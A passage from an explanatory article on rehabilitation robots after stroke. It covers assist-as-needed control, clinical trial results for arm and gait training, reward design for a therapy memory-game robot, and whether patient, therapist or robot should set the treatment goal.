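| Robot | Patient's force | Robot's force | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 N | 0 N | 14 mm |
| r = 0.9 | 12 N | 24 N | 6 mm |
| r = 0.6 | 21 N | 10.5 N | 10.5 mm |

The robot with r at 0.9 gives by far the best tracking, and a patient comparing the two robots would probably find it more comfortable. With this robot, she uses less than half the force she would use alone. With r at 0.6, the tracking error falls by a quarter and she keeps three quarters of her effort.

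Emken and colleagues did not pick r directly. They wrote a cost function for the robot to minimise:

cost = ½ × error² + ½ × λ × (robot's force)²

The weight λ sets the penalty on the robot's force. If λ is zero, the robot supplies whatever force removes the error. For any λ above zero, the solution is r = p / (1 + λK²), where K is the stiffness of the limb, so the robot reduces its force faster than the person does. With the paper's values (p = 0.76, K = 3 N/cm and λ = 0.1), r is 0.76 / 1.9 = 0.40.

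The cost function has no term for learning or recovery. Emken and colleagues acknowledge that the method is optimal technically but not necessarily therapeutically. They chose λ because it gave a reasonable balance in simulation.

### An artificial impairment

Emken and colleagues tested the controller by creating an impairment in ten healthy adults aged 23 to 39. Each person walked on a treadmill with a light robot attached to one lower leg. As the leg swung forward, the robot pushed it upwards with a peak force of about 6% of body weight, so the person stepped too high. Over tens of steps, people learned to counteract the push. When it stopped without warning, their next steps were too low, and the size of this after-effect measured how much they had learned.

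The robot then helped by cancelling part of its own push. This made the first errors much smaller, but the help never faded completely, partly because the robot treated natural variation in step height as error. The team therefore made it respond less to step heights within a person's normal range. The help then faded to zero for all ten people, and their after-effects were about as large as after practice without help.

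Four participants also tried a robot with r set to 0.90, above the average p of 0.76. By the formula, it should have done about 70% of the work, but it cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and people learned significantly less. The real controller also included a term that opposed the known push directly, which probably explains why the robot took over more than the formula predicts.

These participants had healthy nervous systems and learned within minutes, while rehabilitation takes months and involves weakness, spasms and fatigue that the model leaves out. Emken and colleagues also note that assist-as-needed control slows learning because people meet the full difficulty only gradually. In an earlier experiment, briefly enlarging people's errors sped up their learning. The case for assistance is strongest where large errors are dangerous or discouraging, as they can be in walking.

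### Whether the robot's help aids recovery

Trials that compare a robot with a therapist cannot isolate the effect of the robot's help, because the exercises, feedback and amount of practice usually differ too. Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, found 13 randomised trials of arm and hand training in which the two groups differed mainly in the help they got. The table lists five of them, with the average gain on the Fugl-Meyer arm score, which runs from 0 to 66.

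| Comparison | People | Gain with the first | Gain with the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist-as-needed or constant guidance | 38 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| High or low help with finger movements | 30 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Help or no help with hand movements | 19 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Help triggered by brain signals of trying to move, or help unrelated to them | 30 | 3.4* | 0.35* |
| Help triggered by brain signals of imagined movement, or help unrelated to them | 74 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

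*On a shorter version of the scale, from 0 to 54.

The first comparison fits the slacking model, since people who got help only as needed gained twice as much as those the robot always guided. The fourth also suggests that help works better when it depends on the patient's attempt, though the larger trial of a similar method found no significant difference between its groups.

In the finger trial, researchers set the level of help so that one group succeeded in about 82% of attempts and the other in 55%. Recovery did not differ clearly between the groups, but the group with more help tended to be more motivated, and the trends in its favour were strongest among the more severely impaired participants. Although too much help may reduce effort during an exercise, too little may make people less willing to do it at all.

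Choudhuri and colleagues pooled nine trials with 272 stroke survivors and estimated that the groups with fuller or better-targeted help did 0.43 standard deviations better. The plausible range was from slightly below zero to 0.86, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low. They also left out trials in which one group clearly had to try harder than the other, such as comparisons of active with passive training. Slacking would matter most in those trials, so the pooled estimate cannot measure how much it hinders recovery.

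### Arm training against ordinary therapy

The largest trial of robot training for the arm found little benefit. In *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 770 people in the UK to three groups. The first trained on the MIT-Manus, a robot that adapts its help to the patient, for 45 minutes three times a week over 12 weeks. The second spent the same amount of time with a therapist on an enhanced programme of everyday tasks. The third received only usual care, which the other two groups also received.

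The main measure was the Action Research Arm Test, which scores tasks such as grasping and pinching from 0 to 57. Success meant improving by three to six points, depending on how severe the impairment was at the start.

| | Robot | Enhanced therapy | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after 3 months | 44% | 50% | 42% |
| Average cost per person over 6 months | £5,387 | £4,451 | £3,785 |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant. The robot group gained 2.8 points more than the usual-care group on the Fugl-Meyer movement score, but specialists regard about four or five points as the smallest gain that matters to patients. The extra gain did not carry over to arm use or daily activities, and the robot group managed daily activities slightly less well than the enhanced-therapy group.

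The robot adjusted its help, so slacking is not the obvious explanation. The programme may have trained the wrong things. It had no gripping or pinching exercises, while *Evaluation of the enhanced upper limb therapy programme* describes therapists working on goals that each patient had chosen. For a patient who wants to button a shirt, a better movement score is still a proxy for recovery.

One limit of the trial is that a fifth of the usual-care group dropped out, compared with a tenth of the others, mostly because they were disappointed with their group. Rodgers and colleagues also cite an American trial of the same robot in which better movement did lead to better use of the arm, and a pooled analysis of 45 trials of arm robots that found modest gains in daily activities.

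### Walking after stroke

Robots have done better in walking. *Electromechanical-assisted training for walking after stroke* (2025) pooled 101 trials with 4,224 people. Among the 2,148 people in trials that measured independent walking, adding a device to physiotherapy multiplied the odds of walking independently by 1.65. Cochrane's public summary, *Do electronic or robotic gait-training devices help people walk better*, converts this to one more person walking independently for every nine treated.

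The same training increased walking speed by 0.05 m/s and the distance covered in six minutes by 11 metres, which the reviewers do not count as meaningful increases. But someone who no longer needs a hand on her arm to reach the bathroom has gained a great deal, even if she walks no faster. It is unclear whether this benefit lasts, because only eight trials measured independent walking at a later follow-up, and their results are compatible with a large benefit or a small harm.

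In a later trial, *Robot-assisted gait training in people with subacute and chronic stroke*, Stampfer-Kountchev, Mildner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 100 patients at an Austrian clinic to four weeks of either physiotherapy alone or physiotherapy partly replaced by training on a robot with motorised footplates. Total therapy time was the same for both groups. Both improved, but the robot group did not improve significantly more in independent walking or daily activities.

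At the start, 24 people in each group needed help or supervision to walk. After training, 6 of them in the robot group and 12 in the physiotherapy group walked independently. By chance, the robot group had many more of the most severely affected people, which may partly explain its worse result. The therapists sensibly guarded against slacking by raising the difficulty only when patients rated their own exertion at 3 to 5 out of 10 and could control the knee, and by using the passive mode mainly for people who could not yet step.

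Patients in the robot group reported a significantly larger improvement in their quality of life. They knew which treatment they were getting, so enthusiasm for the robot may explain some of the difference. Still, a designer would judge the robot a success if the reward were based on patients' own ratings, but not if it were based on walking ability.

Another trial from 2026, *Effects of Robot-Assisted Gait Training on Stage-Based Lower Limb Motor Recovery*, gave four weeks of robot training to 15 people with recent strokes and compared them with 15 others. More people in the robot group moved up a stage on a scale of leg recovery. The trial was too small to add much to the pooled results.

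### Rewarding engagement or performance

A robot can also use reinforcement learning to choose how hard the next exercise should be. The clearest comparison of rewards for this comes from a robot that only talks and runs games on a tablet, but the same choice of reward would arise for a machine that moves a patient's arm. Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy*, used a memory game in which the robot speaks a sequence of three, five or seven emotion words and the player repeats it on the tablet. After each sequence, the robot picks the next length or gives encouraging or challenging feedback.

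The team compared three rewards. The performance reward gave 1, 2 or 3 points for a correct sequence, depending on its length, and −1 for a wrong one. The engagement reward was a score from −1 to 1 that a program calculated from the player's head position, face and gaze. The third reward was performance plus three times engagement. The robot practised on two simulated players, which the researchers built from data from 20 university students and staff. The two simulated players had similar memory ability, but one was much less engaged.

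Rewarding engagement alone gave the worst game scores, and rewarding performance alone gave the less engaged player the lowest engagement. Combining the two rewards improved her engagement and helped the robot find the right difficulty faster. Adding engagement to the reward made little difference for the engaged player.

Rewarding performance also made the game monotonous, because the robot learned to stick to five words. If a player gets five words right 90% of the time and seven words right 50% of the time, the expected rewards are 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 for five words and 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.0 for seven. The team tried squaring the points for correct answers, which in this example gives expected rewards of 3.5 for five words and 4.0 for seven. The robot then chose seven words in 14 situations instead of 4 for the engaged player, and in 7 instead of 1 for the other. Harder sequences did not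 necessarily raise scores or engagement, and the game did not measure whether they improved anyone's memory, which is what a therapist would want to know.

The engagement score was also unreliable. Some players closed their eyes to concentrate on the words, and the program counted them as disengaged. A robot that maximises such a score could learn to discourage a habit that helps the player.

Finally, six people played against three versions of the robot: one that chose at random, one trained on the simulated players, and one that learned while a supervisor corrected its choices. The supervised version got the highest average ratings. But people played four sessions with it and only one with each of the others, so its rising game scores could reflect practice. The number of corrections the supervisor made also did not clearly fall over the three training sessions.

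### Learning a patient's habits by watching

Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, propose that a robot should learn what a person likes from the exercises she chooses, while keeping her likes separate from the therapist's advice. Their model of what an exercise is worth to her has two parts:

value = personal preference + k × therapist's reward

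The robot knows which exercises the therapist's reward favours, but it has to infer the user's own preferences and k, the weight she gives to the advice. Suppose she values a standing back stretch at 0.8 and a neck stretch lying down at 0.2, and today's advice adds k to the neck stretch. If k is 0.3, the neck stretch is worth 0.5 and she does the back stretch. If k is 0.9, it is worth 1.1 and she follows the advice. Because the advice changes from day to day, the robot can gradually separate her preferences from k.

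Four healthy people aged 20 to 24 tried this for a week, with two ten-minute sessions a day. They chose from 16 exercises for preventing strain injuries, and the robot's predictions of how long they would exercise improved with more sessions. For instance, it learned that one person preferred standing exercises and back exercises. The study did not test whether using these predictions led anyone to exercise more, or whether the method works for patients.

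The weakness for rehabilitation is that a patient's choices do not show why she made them. A patient who never picks the wrist exercise might find it dull, painful or impossible. After a stroke, a patient may avoid the exercises for her weaker arm, and a robot that optimised only the first part of the formula would stop offering them.

### Who should set the objective

The argument for following the patient's preferences is that she decides what the recovery is for. Getting back to cooking takes different training from getting back to walking the dog, and a movement score doesn't distinguish between those goals. She also has to do the exercises to benefit from them, and Woodworth and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are more likely to keep to a plan that suits them.

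There is also an ethical reason. A robot that withholds help without telling the user, so that she will try harder, is acting for her benefit in a way she may not know about or want. This fits the definition of robot-mediated paternalism that Ghosh and colleagues gave in the case of María.

Therapists have good reasons to overrule a patient's preference for an easy session. They can recognise slacking that the patient may not notice, and they know that the useful amount of practice may be more than anyone would choose for comfort. *Does more rehabilitation lead to better upper limb outcomes after stroke* found larger gains with more hours of arm therapy, including in one study that compared 45 hours with 15, though the certainty of the evidence is low. Some robots therefore learn from the therapist. *Introducing CARESSER* describes one that learns how much help to give in a mental exercise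 and is evaluated on whether that help matches what the therapist would prefer.

Agreement with the therapist's choices is not a measure of recovery, and therapists make mistakes. When Stolarz and colleagues simulated a supervisor who erred 10% or 20% of the time, the robot took longer to learn, and the need for corrections did not always fall.

Long-term outcomes are closest to what the patient needs, but a robot cannot learn much from them during treatment. In the RATULS trial, patients attended up to 36 sessions before researchers measured the main outcome, and the trial needed over 700 people to detect a difference of 15 percentage points between groups. One patient's result cannot show which sessions helped. Trials can still check whether gains on a quicker proxy, such as effort or a movement score, lead to anything patients value. Long-term outcomes are not neutral, because someone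 has to choose which one to use. In the Austrian trial, the results for walking ability and quality of life differed.

The patient should probably choose the goal, the therapist should set the range of effort and difficulty likely to reach it, and the robot should adjust within that range. Many apparent conflicts between patient and therapist are between two of the patient's own wishes, such as having an easy session today and being able to dress herself by the summer. The therapist can explain why the robot will limit its help and ask whether she agrees. If she understands the likely harm to her recovery and still wants more help, or wants to stop, that should normally be her decision. More help may even be good therapy, since the finger trial suggests that a severely impaired patient who keeps failing may need it to stay motivated, even if she works a little less hard in each session.
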